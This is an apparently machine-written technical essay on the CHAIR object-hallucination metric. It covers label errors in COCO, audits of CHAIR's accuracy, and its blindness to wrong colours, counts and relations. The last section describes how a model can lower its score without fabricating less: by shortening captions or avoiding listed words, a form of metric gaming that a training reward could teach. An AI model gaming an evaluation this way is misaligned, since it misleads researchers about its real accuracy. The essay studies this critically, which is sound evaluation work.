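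| According to COCO's annotations | Really present | Really absent | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent, chosen at random | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Absent, common objects | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| Absent, frequent companions | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |

Most of the overlooked objects were hard to see. They included people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases often depended on definitions, such as whether "bear" includes teddy bears.

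Across POPE's three versions, only 1.7% of the objects recorded as absent were really there. False alarms, where the reported object is really there, can make up a much larger share of a model's apparent fabrications, because a model with good vision will report an overlooked chair more often than a chair that doesn't exist.

The published counts limit how large this effect can be. The version with frequent companions has 1,500 questions about objects recorded as absent, but 33 of these objects (2.2%) are actually present. By the original labels, Ovis2-8B, an open vision-language model, wrongly answered yes to 132 of the 1,500 questions. If it recognised all 33 overlooked objects, a quarter of its apparent fabrications would be correct. InternVL2.5-26B answered yes 361 times, so its share could be at most 9%. As models fabricate less, the annotators' omissions can account for a larger share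 of the remaining apparent fabrications. The omissions should affect CHAIR somewhat less than POPE, because the human captions mention some of the objects the annotators missed.

The opposite problem is larger. As the first row of the table shows, 9.3% of the objects recorded as present were not there. The annotators had labelled parsley as broccoli, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. If a model makes the same mistake and mentions broccoli, CHAIR counts the word as correct.

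Models seem to make many of the same mistakes as the annotators. In the version with randomly chosen objects, correcting the labels raised the count of wrong "yes" answers from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B and from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B. The original labels had hidden about half of these models' errors because the annotators had also wrongly recorded the objects as present.

The corrections also changed how the 17 models Neuhaus and Hein tested ranked by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three versions. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The original top twelve were within 1.4 percentage points of each other, so modest label errors could reorder them. Researchers who compare CHAIR scores should be similarly careful with small differences.

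Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger check in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They had people mark every visible object of COCO's 80 categories in 5,000 photographs, draw a box around each one and vote on its category, with at least 11 votes per object. This raised the number of labelled objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. In a separate check of 600 photographs, experts found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new labels missed 6.1%.

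These figures exaggerate the problem for CHAIR because they count every individual object, while CHAIR needs only one label per category in each photograph. If the annotators labelled nine books on a shelf and missed the tenth, the omission doesn't change the CHAIR score. The new labels also split up groups that the original annotators had marked as a whole, and most of the missing objects were small. Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing labels in all, but only 2,685 when they required a height of at least 40 pixels and strong agreement between voters.

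Penquitt and colleagues found far fewer wrong names than Neuhaus and Hein. Only 254 objects had the wrong category, equal to 0.7% of the original labels. But the two studies counted differently. Penquitt and colleagues counted a wrong name when an old and a new box overlapped but had different categories. Neuhaus and Hein checked whether a category appeared anywhere in the photograph, and counted each category at most once. A crowd of correctly labelled people therefore lowers the error rate much more in Penquitt and colleagues' study. Neuhaus and Hein's method is more relevant to CHAIR, although their sample of 500 photographs is small.

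Changing the photographs and their record can even change which model appears to fabricate most. Chen and colleagues labelled descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs and of 5,000 from Objects365, another dataset with labelled objects. The share of object words that counted as fabricated, again for first mentions only, was:

| Model | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 34.4% |
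| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 39.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 43.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 37.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% | 41.3% |

InstructBLIP has the highest rate on COCO and the lowest on Objects365. Gemma goes from the lowest to the second highest. The models may behave differently on the two sets of photographs. But Objects365 also has no human captions to fill gaps in its labels, and newer models may mention more of the real objects that its annotators missed. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, or whether both are, so it is weak evidence about which model is more truthful.

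### How often is CHAIR wrong?

Ben-Kish and colleagues checked CHAIR's decisions by hand for four captioning models: BLIP-2, BLIP-Large, GIT-Base and OFA-Large. They looked at 428 object mentions from each. All of these were words that CHAIR could recognise, so the results don't include unlisted objects. Added together, the four sets of decisions are:

| | CHAIR: correct | CHAIR: fabricated | Total |
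|---|---|---|---|
| Really present | 1,659 | 8 | 1,667 |
| Really fabricated | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| Total | 1,673 | 39 | 1,712 |

CHAIR classified 98.7% of the mentions correctly, mostly because nearly all of them were accurate. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 97.4% of the time. CHAIR missed 14 of the 45 fabricated objects (31%), and 8 of its 39 flags (21%) were wrong.

These percentages are based on very few fabrications. If the 45 fabricated objects are a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 46%. The share of wrong flags could be about 11% to 36%. The uncertainty may be greater, because mistakes about the same photograph are not independent. No single model had more than 15 fabrications, so the audit can't show whether CHAIR works better for one model than for another.

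Ben-Kish and colleagues summarise each model's results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real objects that CHAIR accepts and the share of fabricated ones that it flags. Balanced accuracy ranges from 0.77 to 0.90 across the models. Their main table appears to swap the figures for BLIP-2 and BLIP-Large, judging by the counts in their appendix, but this doesn't affect the pooled results. Ben-Kish and colleagues attribute CHAIR's errors largely to its coarse synonym groups.

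The misses and false alarms partly cancel out in the overall score. The true fabrication rate was 2.6% (45 of 1,712), and CHAIR's figure was 2.3% (39 of 1,712). CHAIR therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the average here, but it is much less reliable for identifying which words are fabricated.

The cancellation doesn't hold at every fabrication rate. Let *c* again be the true rate among listed mentions, *s* the share of fabrications that CHAIR flags, and *f* the share of real objects that it flags by mistake. The rate that CHAIR reports is

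$$c_{\text{reported}} = sc + f(1-c)$$

In the audit, *s* was 31/45, about 0.69, and *f* was 8/1,667, about 0.005. With these values, a model that never fabricated a listed object would still have a CHAIRi of 0.5%. If the true rate fell by one percentage point, CHAIRi would fall by only about 0.7 points.

The flags also become less reliable as models improve. If the true rate fell from 10% to 1%, the share of flags that are right would fall from about 94% to about 59%, because false alarms would stay nearly constant while real fabrications became rare. This assumes that *s* and *f* don't change from one model to another, which is doubtful.

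The value of *f* is probably higher for the long descriptions that researchers score today. The audited models wrote short captions, which leave little room for remarks about who might enjoy a park. Kaul and colleagues checked longer descriptions and put CHAIR's overall error rate at about 8.8%, which fits this explanation. The two checks also used different models and sampling, so text length may not be the only reason for the gap between 1.3% and 8.8%.

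### When other research relies on CHAIR's labels

A wrong flag matters more when researchers use CHAIR's decisions as the correct answers in another experiment, as Chen and colleagues did when they compared seven detection methods. Two of the methods use only the model's next-word probabilities, and the other five use signals inside the model, such as its attention to the image.

Some label errors would do little harm to such a comparison. On the scale used earlier, a detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fabricated word as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Call this chance *A*, written as a fraction. Let *p* be the share of flagged words that are really fabricated and *q* the share of unflagged words that are. If CHAIR's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's ratings, then

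$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (p-q)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In Ben-Kish and colleagues' audit, *p* was 31/39 and *q* was 14/1,673, so *p* − *q* was about 0.79. Detectors with true scores of 90 and 80 would appear to score about 81 and 74. Both would look worse than they are, and the gap between them would narrow, but the better detector would still rank higher.

CHAIR's mistakes are probably related to the detectors' ratings. Rating words by position alone did about as well as the best detectors, but models often end a description with a general remark, such as who would enjoy the place. If CHAIR wrongly flags "people" in the last sentence, a method that rates late words as suspect is credited with finding a fabrication. Detectors based on attention could benefit too, because a model can write a general remark with little attention to the image. The same concern applies to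 Jana and colleagues' finding that CHAIR flagged more of the words that LLaVA-1.5 wrote while paying little attention to the image.

Chen and colleagues left out "orange" to deal with the problem, but they also repeated the analyses with the word included and reached the same conclusions. They took care to find the right word in the model's output. Earlier studies had used the first place where the letters appeared, so a label for "table" could end up on "tablecloth".

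The researchers' most useful check addressed words taken out of context. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each description and the list of object words that CHAIR had found in it, and asked it to decide whether each word referred to an object in the picture. The instructions included examples such as "phone" in "phone number" and a person who is only hypothetical. The researchers then removed the words that didn't refer to objects and tested all seven detectors again.

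For Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, this removed 10% to 15% of the object words, which is a lot compared with the 15% to 21% that CHAIR had flagged for these models in the main analysis. The removed words had not necessarily been flagged, since CHAIR accepts "phone" in "phone number" if the record contains a phone. But if many of them had been, a large part of the supposed fabrications would be false alarms.

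Even so, the detectors' relative performance stayed about the same, and they responded to the other experiments in the same way. Chen and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the errors in CHAIR's labels. This is convincing for errors of context, because the filter removed the kind of false alarm that could have favoured late words.

One of their main experiments also doesn't depend on labels for which words are fabricated, because it compares a detector's ratings of the same word after changing the text before it. The researchers took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later and deleted all the sentences before them, which moved the words towards the start. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, so the words stayed about as late as before. They compared the two versions to estimate how much of the change in a detector's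 ratings came from position alone. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, it was about 93% and 98% for the two attention-based methods.

The filter's language model received the description but not the photograph. It could remove a hypothetical person, but it couldn't correct a duck that was really a goose or check whether a chair in the background was real. Words that passed the filter kept the labels CHAIR had given them.

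Chen and colleagues suggest that models mention large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and make more mistakes about the small ones. Penquitt and colleagues found that COCO's annotators left out small objects most often. Some of the late words that CHAIR flags may therefore be correct mentions of small objects that the annotators missed, which would make a word's position look like a better predictor of fabrication than it is.

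A further test by Chen and colleagues fits both explanations. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, the flagged words came much earlier and position lost its advantage as a predictor. This would happen if the model fabricated more when describing small things, or if the annotators had missed more of the small things it described correctly. To separate the two, someone would have to check a sample of the flagged words against the photographs.

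## Why can it not see a wrong colour, number or relation?

Even if CHAIR had a word for every object and a perfect record of every photograph, it would still miss many errors, because it keeps only the names of objects and discards the rest of the sentence. It would find no error in a caption that names the right objects but says false things about all of them.

### Same names, same score

Take a photograph of a man walking a black dog, with nobody else in view. The record contains "person" and "dog". A model might describe it in any of these ways:

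| Caption | What the program keeps | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A man walks a black dog. | person, dog | nothing |
| A dog chases a man. | dog, person | the action, and who is acting on whom |
| Two men and a white dog. | person, dog | the number and the colour |
| A man carries a dog. | person, dog | the action |

All four captions have a CHAIRi of 0/2, full object recall and no fabrication under CHAIRs. Only the first is true.

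The same thing happens with any photograph. CHAIRi, CHAIRs and object recall use nothing from a caption except the list of categories the program finds in it, including repeats, so two captions with the same list get the same scores. Word order makes no difference, except in a few fixed phrases such as "hot dog". For example, "Black walks dog a a man" gets the same scores as the first caption in the table.

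The metric misses wrong attributes (a white dog for a black one), wrong numbers (two men for one), wrong actions (carrying for walking), wrong positions (a dog behind the man when it is in front) and swapped roles (a dog walking a man). Similarly, checking a summary against a list of company names does not reveal that the summary has reversed the buyer and the seller.

Some of these mistakes are worse than an invented bench. A caption that falsely describes the man as kicking the dog makes him look cruel, but it still gets a perfect score.

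A wrong count can improve the score. The program turns "men" into "man", so it counts "two men" as one mention, but a model can also mention the extra person separately. If the umbrella in "a man, a dog and an umbrella" is invented, the caption's CHAIRi is 1/3. Adding "another man" who isn't there lowers it to 1/4, because the program counts him as a correct mention of a person.

COCO contains some of the information needed to check colours, numbers and relations. Its annotators outlined many objects individually, so a program could often count the dogs, and its human captions mention some colours and actions. CHAIR reduces the annotations and captions to a set of category names before it compares anything. SPICE compares statements such as "the dog is black", so it can distinguish some captions that differ in these details, but only using details that appear in a human caption.

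### What people find in plain descriptions

Researchers classify these errors differently. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating fabrications word by word, classifies them by the number of objects involved. An attribute error gives one object a wrong property, as in "white shelf" or "sleeping woman". A relation error joins two objects wrongly, as in "mirror above the sink" or "man holding an apple". *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) has separate types for number, location and the direction something faces. If a model says a cup is on the table when it is on the floor, that would be a location error in *HalDec-Bench* but a relation error in *HalLoc*. When a caption calls an acoustic guitar electric, *ALOHa* counts it as a fabricated object. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

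The most useful figures for judging CHAIR come from ordinary descriptions, since those are what it scores. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *ZINA*, collected about 6,900 of them from twelve models. They had 211 people mark the wrong words and assign each error to one of six types. The resulting dataset, VisionHall, gives these shares, with separate figures for three of the models:

| Type of error | All twelve models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
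|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 41.6% | 30.1% | 27.3% | 40.4% |
| Attribute | 31.1% | 34.7% | 33.8% | 36.7% |
| Number | 10.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| Relation | 9.1% | 8.2% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| Misread text | 3.2% | 12.3% | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Wrong name of a person or place | 4.6% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

Attribute, number and relation errors together make up 50% to 55% of the total in every column. So CHAIR can't detect about half of the errors people marked, even with a complete word list. Most of these are attribute errors.

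These are shares of all errors, so they don't measure how often a model makes errors. The larger Qwen model has a bigger share of object errors than the smaller one, but that may be because it misreads fewer signs. The twelve models also include several old ones, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

Saito and colleagues' benchmark covers newer models and gives error rates. Annotators checked about 93,000 sentences that ten models wrote about images, and marked a sentence as incorrect if any detail was wrong. They found an error in 26.6% of the sentences from ShareGPT's captioning model, released in 2023. The rate was 6.5% for GPT-5 and 7.6% for Gemini-3-Pro. GPT-5 wrote about 4.5 sentences per image, so ten of its descriptions would contain about three wrong sentences.

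Attribute errors were the most common type for many of the models. Saito and colleagues observe that the mistakes often involve visual details or the relationships between objects and are hard to spot. They rechecked 539 sentences and found 97% of the labels correct. That accuracy is good, but a 3% label error rate is nearly half the size of a 6.5% sentence error rate, so the exact figures for the best models are uncertain.

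Invented objects seem to be getting rarer. According to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which compares a decade of models, recent ones invented very few objects in their descriptions. Older captioning systems invented more, particularly on images from outside COCO. If that trend continues and other errors decline more slowly, CHAIR will cover a shrinking share of errors.

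Not every study finds so many errors outside its object category. *HALP* (2026) reports error rates by type for eight models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest rates for attributes (4.87%) and relations (0.87%). Another model had the lowest rate for objects, 5.81%, so Qwen must have made more object errors than attribute errors. However, GPT-4 judged the models' answers to questions, with lenient instructions to flag only clear contradictions and inventions, so it may have accepted a slightly wrong colour more readily than a nonexistent dog.

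### Are relation errors more common than invented objects?

In VisionHall, people marked more than four object errors for each relation error. But Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*, conclude that relations are a more serious problem than objects for most models.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Tri-HE, has 300 images and 1,226 questions. The images come from GQA, a dataset that includes a scene graph for each image. A scene graph records the objects in an image and the relations between them, which can be written as triplets such as (man, walking, dog). Wu and colleagues kept only clear images with at least five recorded relations. They asked GPT-4V, an older vision-language model, to write ten questions about each image, with answers and the triplets that justified them. Three people then discarded the faulty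 questions and answers, leaving about four questions per image.

The model under test answers each question in its own words. GPT-4 breaks the answer into (object, relation, object) triplets. Without access to the image, it then checks whether each triplet is supported by the scene graph or can be inferred from it. If not, GPT-4 also identifies whether an object or the relation is at fault. The fabrication rate of an answer is the share of its triplets that fail. Wu and colleagues average this over the questions about an image and then over the images.

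In one example, the model LLaVA described a picture of a train station and said that people were walking around the area. The graph contains the people and the area but no relation like "walking around", so this is a relation error. LLaVA also inferred that the place was a popular spot for socialising. The graph contains no such spot, so the benchmark counts this as an object error.

The main results, as shares of all triplets, were:

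| Model | Object errors | Relation errors |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.32% | 25.25% |
| InstructBLIP | 22.19% | 24.50% |
| LLaVA | 19.88% | 22.46% |
| Shikra | 18.55% | 23.65% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.63% | 22.03% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 22.30% | 17.86% |
| InternLM-X2 | 18.25% | 20.58% |

Relation errors exceed object errors for all seven models except MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-3.2. For LLaVA-1.5, the relation was wrong in more than half of the failed triplets.

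Wu and colleagues checked the method by having people rate, on a five-point scale, how much of each answer about 20 of the images was fabricated. The correlation between these ratings and GPT-4's verdicts ranged from 0.43 for MiniGPT-4 to 0.81 for LLaVA, and was 0.63 for LLaVA-1.5. It was lower for every model when GPT-4 judged sentences instead of triplets, so splitting answers into triplets does seem to help. But the raters gave each answer a single score, without separating objects from relations, so their agreement with GPT-4 supports the total rates but not the claim that relations are worse.

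That claim depends on the judge. In a later test with Llama 3.3 as the judge, object errors exceeded relation errors for all four models. Two of them, InternLM-X2 and LLaMA-3.2, had been in the main table, and both had lower relation error rates in the later test. InternLM-X2's fell from 20.58% to 12.46%, while its object error rate hardly changed, from 18.25% to 19.29%. LLaMA-3.2's relation error rate fell from 17.86% to 13.51%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 26.16% object errors and 11.83% relation errors.

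GPT-4 is probably the better judge, because its correlation with the human ratings for InternLM-X2 was 0.72, compared with 0.53 for Llama 3.3. But the ranking of the models reverses when the judge changes, so it is weak evidence about them.

The scene graphs may also inflate the relation rate. A picture with *n* objects has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs that could stand in some relation. Ten objects give 90 pairs, and Tri-HE's graphs contain about 19 triplets on average. An annotator can list nearly all the objects in a picture but can't list everything that is true of each pair. A model may therefore state a true relation that the graph lacks, and the judge may count it as invented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of GQA's graphs are incomplete. They added triplets from GPT-4V's explanations after people had checked them, and the judge may accept a relation that follows from others,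 which should reduce the problem but can't remove it.

The questions encourage speculation because the researchers told GPT-4V to write ones whose answers are not directly observable in the image. One asks what season it might be, judging by people's clothes, and another asks how a person might be related to an animal. A model that has to guess will make more unsupported statements than one that only has to describe the image. The questions are a reasonable test of inference, but CHAIR scores plain descriptions, and VisionHall is the better guide for those.

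Tri-HE also has trouble with two of the errors in the captions about the man and the dog. Its definition counts a relation as an error only if the relation appears nowhere in the scene graph. If the graph contains (man, walking, dog) and a model says that the dog is walking the man, both objects and the relation are in the graph. Wu and colleagues call this a "prediction error" and exclude it from their definition of fabrication. However, their instructions to GPT-4 don't include this exception, so the relation rate may include some swapped roles.

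Colour is another difficulty, because an object in a triplet can be a phrase such as "white dog". If the dog is black, the judge could mark the object as wrong, which would count a wrong attribute as an invented object. The object rate can therefore include wrong attributes, and there is no separate rate for them. The instructions also tell the judge to treat "man" and "woman" as equivalent because both are people, which repeats one of CHAIR's faults.

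### Asking about relations, colours and numbers directly

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking about one detail at a time. *Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns triplets from Visual Genome, another collection of images with scene graphs, into more than 21,000 questions about 11,084 images. Four experts reviewed each question at least three times and removed those that a model could answer without looking at the image, such as whether a window is on a wall.

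Reefknot divides relations into positions, such as "behind" or "on", and actions or states, such as "eating" or "watching". Each kind has yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions with four options, and open questions. The error rates for two of the twelve models were:

| | GPT-4o | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, yes/no | 32.6% | 40.7% |
| Positions, multiple choice | 40.9% | 59.4% |
| Positions, open | 42.7% | 48.9% |
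| Actions, yes/no | 26.3% | 34.2% |
| Actions, multiple choice | 11.5% | 29.2% |
| Actions, open | 48.8% | 54.5% |

Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time on the yes/no questions and 75% of the time on multiple choice. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve, was therefore far from reliable on positions, although it did much better when it had to choose between actions.

Zheng and colleagues say that models consistently make more errors about positions than about actions. That is true of every model on multiple choice, but on the open questions six of the twelve models, including GPT-4o, did worse on actions. The open questions are also the hardest to mark. A language model checks whether the answer and the recorded relation imply each other, so it may reject a true answer that describes the scene in another way. For example, if a man is both holding and eating a sandwich, the record may mention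 only one.

Reefknot is sometimes cited for claims it can't support. Wu, Wang and Cai (2025), in *ChainMPQ*, write that relations account for nearly 40% of all fabrications, and credit the figure to Zheng and colleagues. But Reefknot's questions are all about relations, so its error rates can't show what share of all errors involves them. In VisionHall the share was 9%.

*ChainMPQ* reports results for newer models on two other sets of yes/no questions about relations, MMRel and R-Bench. Without any correction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 66.1% of the MMRel questions and 79.9% of the R-Bench questions correctly, while InternVL3.5-8B scored 71.4% and 82.3%. Both did better than the older LLaVA-1.5, which scored 59.0% and 71.2%, but even InternVL3.5-8B got more than a quarter of the MMRel answers wrong.

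Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, test larger and more recent models. Part of their benchmark, UniHall, asks separately about the existence, attributes and relations of objects. The shares of answers that their automatic check flagged as fabricated were:

| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
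| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21.5% | 22.3% | 39.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% | 28.6% | 30.0% |

All five models were best at telling whether an object is there (existence) and worst at telling what it is doing or where it is (relations). GPT-5.2 failed about twice as often on relations as on existence.

The error rates are less trustworthy than their order. Zhou and colleagues compared their check with human judgments, and the accuracy, recall and F1 they report imply that people agreed with only about 55% of its flags, so the true error rates are probably lower. The order could also partly reflect the choice of questions, since the relation questions may be harder than the existence questions.

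For numbers, *CDH-Bench* (2026) has separate scores for counting, attributes and relations. It compares ordinary images with images that defy common sense, where a model has to report what it sees and not what it expects. On the images that defy common sense, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored as follows:

| | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 85% | 84% |
| Counting | 96% | 79% |
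| Relations | 90% | 82% |

Counting was the model's best category with yes/no questions and its worst with multiple choice, so any report of how well a model counts needs to state the question format. The multiple-choice counting score was almost the same on ordinary images (80%) as on strange ones, so the strangeness of the images was not the main difficulty.

GPT-5.4 answered 93.3% of the yes/no questions correctly on ordinary images but only 63.7% on images that defy common sense. Such errors are especially easy for CHAIR to miss. If a photograph showed a blue banana and a model called it yellow, the caption would still mention a banana and the record would contain one.

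None of these question sets measures how often captions contain errors. A model writing a description can leave out a relation it has low confidence in, but a question about that relation requires it to answer. The tests do show that models still have trouble with these details, and human checks of descriptions show that captions contain such errors too.

### Was CHAIR ever supposed to catch them?

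People who use CHAIR can fairly reply that it was built to check only whether objects are present and should not be faulted for ignoring colour. The title of Rohrbach and colleagues' paper, *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, reflects that scope.

Chen and colleagues restrict their study to invented objects in captions because these provide the clearest labels for right and wrong. People usually agree on whether a dog is in a picture, but less often on whether its coat is grey or brown, or whether a man is waiting or resting. Saito and colleagues needed an "unknown" label for sentences that annotators couldn't settle.

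Invented objects can also lead to further errors. Wada and colleagues give the example of a model that mentions apples when there are none and then describes where they are in relation to other things. Inventing fewer objects can therefore prevent some relation errors that CHAIR doesn't count, but it does nothing directly to prevent false statements about objects that are in the picture.

The defence holds as long as the conclusion is also about objects. CHAIR is a suitable test of the claim that a method makes LLaVA-1.5 mention fewer absent objects from COCO's 80 categories, although it makes some mistakes with the words on its list. The same is true for a study that compares ways of detecting invented objects.

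Research on relations shows how to match the test to the claim. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) targets action-relation errors, and it tests spatial relations and invented objects separately before claiming that its method also helps with those. *ChainMPQ* notes that CHAIR and POPE focus mainly on objects, and it uses MMRel and R-Bench instead because its method is meant to correct relations.

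The defence fails when a paper reports only CHAIR and concludes that a model "hallucinates less" or describes images more truthfully. Most readers will assume that this conclusion covers colours, numbers and actions. Stating the metric's limits elsewhere in the paper doesn't make the broader conclusion true.

A rough calculation shows how much such a claim can overstate an improvement. In VisionHall, about 42% of the errors were object errors. In Wang and Lai's check of Qwen3-VL-8B, about half of the invented objects were on AMBER's list. If both proportions held for one model, invented objects on the list would make up about 21% of its errors. A method that halved them and changed nothing else would roughly halve CHAIRi but remove only about 10% of all errors. A paper that reported this as "half as much hallucination" would overstate the improvement about fivefold. The two proportions come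 from different models and images, so these figures are only illustrative.

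## How can a model lower its score without fabricating less?

A model can lower its CHAIR score by describing less, repeating itself or avoiding the words on the metric's list, although readers usually take a lower score to mean that its descriptions have become more accurate. Researchers who use the score as a training reward may accidentally teach a model to do these things.

### Saying less

Longer captions tend to have a higher CHAIRs because they have more chances to go wrong. If each of *n* listed mentions has the same independent chance *p* of naming an absent object, all of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the expected score is

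$$\text{CHAIR}_s = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 5%, the expected CHAIRs is 46% for captions with 12 listed mentions and 18.5% for captions with 4. CHAIRi is 5% for both, and the shorter captions average only 3.8 correct mentions, compared with 11.4 in the longer ones.

In practice CHAIRi often falls too, because inventions cluster towards the end of a caption, as both Rohrbach et al. and Chen et al. found. Suppose the chance of an invention is 2% for each of the first four mentions, 5% for each of the next four and 8% for each of the last four. The average is still 5%, and CHAIRs is still about 46%. If the model stops after four mentions, CHAIRi drops to 2% and CHAIRs to about 8%, although the model recognises objects no better than before.

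Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, report how much a length limit alone can do. They ran the same unmodified LLaVA model with two limits:

| | Limit of 512 tokens | Limit of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRs | 46.2% | 21.0% |
| CHAIRi | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Object recall | 80.3% | 66.3% |
| Average length in words | 97.2 | 54.9 |

The model always chose the most likely next token, so its shorter captions should be the openings of the longer ones. Stopping early lowered CHAIRs by 25 points. Xing and colleagues' method, which changes how the model tracks positions in the image, lowered it by 3.2 points at the higher limit, with almost the same caption length and recall. Someone who saw only the CHAIRs figures would think that cutting captions short was far better.

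The prompt can have a similar effect. When Nguyen and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for a short caption, its CHAIRs was 3.1%, compared with 60.9% when they asked for a detailed description. When they added instructions meant to discourage invented objects, CHAIRs fell from 59.1% to 45.1%, but object recall also fell, from 71.3% to 63.1%.

Leaving details out of a caption can be reasonable. Shorter captions contain fewer false statements, and Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people disagreed about whether they preferred correct captions or fuller ones. Those who prefer correct captions may want a model to omit whatever it can't identify reliably. But it is a mistake to present the resulting lower score as evidence that the model interprets images more accurately.

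### A method that halved its captions

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, are unusually open about this trade-off. Attention heads are the parts of the network that determine how much it draws on the image and on earlier words. The researchers ranked the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B by how much their attention to the image dropped around invented objects. They switched off candidates one at a time, measured the effect on the probability of the invented words, and selected the 32 heads with the largest effect.

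The researchers made two changes based on these heads. The first was an adapter, a small set of trainable weights that alters only the chosen heads. They trained it to prefer human COCO captions to the model's own captions containing inventions. Human captions are short, so this training also taught the model to be brief. The second was a controller that makes some object words less likely while the model writes. On 400 COCO images, the results were:

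| Version | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Controller only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

With both changes, object recall fell from 78% to 70%.

Brevity could explain much of this improvement. If listed mentions fell in proportion to words, the formula would give a drop in CHAIRs from 37% to about 20% with no change in the error rate per mention. That estimate is crude, because recall fell by only about a tenth while the length halved, so the captions probably lost more padding than objects. But the modified model also did no better than a simple length limit at lowering CHAIRs for each point of recall lost. It lowered CHAIRs by 14 points and recall by 8, a ratio of 1.75. In the test by Xing and colleagues, the length limit lowered CHAIRs by 25.2 points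 and recall by 14, a ratio of 1.8. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and starting lengths.

Sandhu and colleagues also compared the versions under three fixed limits:

| Limit | Unmodified: CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words | Both changes: CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 28.0% | 10.7% | 49.5 | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.9 |
| 80 tokens | 36.5% | 13.8% | 60.8 | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |
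| 128 tokens | 51.3% | 17.9% | 84.2 | 21.5% | 9.2% | 43.7 |

The modified model does better at every limit, and its relative advantage in CHAIRs grows from 23% to 58%, so the improvement does not depend on one particular limit. Sandhu and colleagues also conclude that generating less cannot explain the whole reduction, but the test does not support this because captions generated under the same limit can still differ in length. At 64 tokens, the modified model's captions are still 44% shorter, and the formula would predict a CHAIRs of about 17% from that difference alone. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and call a matched comparison with human ratings the most important missing control.

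A fairer comparison takes captions of similar length from two different rows. The unmodified model wrote 49.5 words at the lowest limit, and the modified one wrote 43.7 at the highest. Their CHAIRs scores are 28.0% and 21.5%, and their CHAIRi scores are 10.7% and 9.2%. A small improvement that length doesn't explain therefore seems plausible, but it is much smaller than the 30-point gap in the last row. The comparison is still imperfect because the limit cut the unmodified captions off partway. The limits alone also don't fully explain why the modified captions grew by 14 words between the last two limits after barely growing between the first two.

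Another of their experiments tested whether the choice of heads matters. On 200 other images, the model with an adapter for randomly chosen heads, trained in the same way, had a CHAIRs of 40.0%, no better than the unmodified model. With the adapter for the selected heads, it scored 10.0%. So the selected heads have a special influence on the score. But the training rewarded brevity as well as accuracy, and the model may have learned to be brief through these heads.

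### When CHAIRs improves and CHAIRi does not

If shorter captions lower CHAIRs but leave CHAIRi unchanged, the model is probably saying less at the same error rate. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They compared several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including the earlier VTI, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal state, and their own EGDR, which makes such an adjustment more readily when the model is uncertain about the next word.

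| Method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.3% | 96.1 |
| VTI | 36.0% | 15.6% | 78.3 |
| EGDR | 29.0% | 13.6% | 87.6 |

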